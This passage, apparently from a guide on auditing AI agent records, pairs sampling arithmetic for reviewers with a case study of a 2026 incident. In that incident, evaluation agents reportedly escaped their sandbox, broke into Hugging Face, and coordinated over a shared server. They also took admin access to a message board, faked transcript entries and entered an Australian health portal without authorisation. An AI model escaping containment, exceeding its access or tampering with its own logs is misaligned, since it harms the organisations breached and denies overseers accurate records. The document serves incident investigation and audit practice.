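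- **The reviewer recognises every broken chain.** If they catch only 80% of them, 59 passes support a limit of about 6.25% instead of 5%.
- **The reviewer fixes the sample size in advance and replaces nothing.** Swapping an artifact with missing records for an easier one makes the result meaningless.

The result applies only to the period and the systems on the list. Sampling without repeats from a short list only makes the estimate slightly more cautious.

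A plan that allows one failure needs 93 samples. The reviewer has to choose this plan before sampling begins, because extending a sample of 59 after seeing a failure gives the company a second chance to pass. To show a failure rate below 1%, the reviewer needs 299 samples without a failure.

A rate just under 5% may still be too high. In a company with 2,000 artifacts, it could mean nearly 100 broken chains, and they might all belong to one important agent. Artifacts that matter most, such as grants and payments, should have a separate sample.

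### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline and identify the credentials involved, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

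*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The investigators found these actions in logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs.

The two companies found the origin only when they compared records. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept in an outside account. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

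OpenAI had relevant records weeks earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents exchanging messages through a shared package server, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. At the time, many research workloads used one shared credential for the server. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July.

OpenAI then let outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. They mainly used about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and a language model's check of the transcripts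 for signs of the attack indicated that about 700 of these agents had taken part. To reconstruct what happened, the researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

The researchers' first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was far from complete. The researchers took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they found the author of only 3. OpenAI later found 6 of the 15 with a closer search, and a larger sample suggested the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

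OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the agent behind another 6. If all six partial matches are right, only one message could not be traced to an agent, and the method above puts the share of messages from missing agents below 4.7% with 95% confidence. The transcripts also had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

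The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers used moments when an agent had seen a clock as known times and estimated when the actions in between happened. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to lie close together, so the checks barely tested stretches with few of them, where an estimate could be hours off.

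Several things remained uncertain:

- **Whether the transcripts were accurate.** Agents had faked some entries in more than 7% of them. The researchers found only small tests of this kind, but they could not rule out tampering that left no trace.
- **Whether the message board was intact.** OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers think significant changes unlikely.
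- **Whether the analysis was right.** There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. The researchers also could not exclude the possibility that the model had misled them.

The forward search is still going on. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In one case, on 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public drug spending entered an Australian health services portal without authorisation. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found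 the incident on 11 August while reviewing past activity and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The same article describes a mistake in how OpenAI interpreted some alerts. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent's attempt to reach an outside service had failed, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. A reviewer should therefore check what an agent did separately from whether it succeeded.

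Investigators with only an outside view can establish less. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, noticed unusual agent activity on US federal and state government websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.
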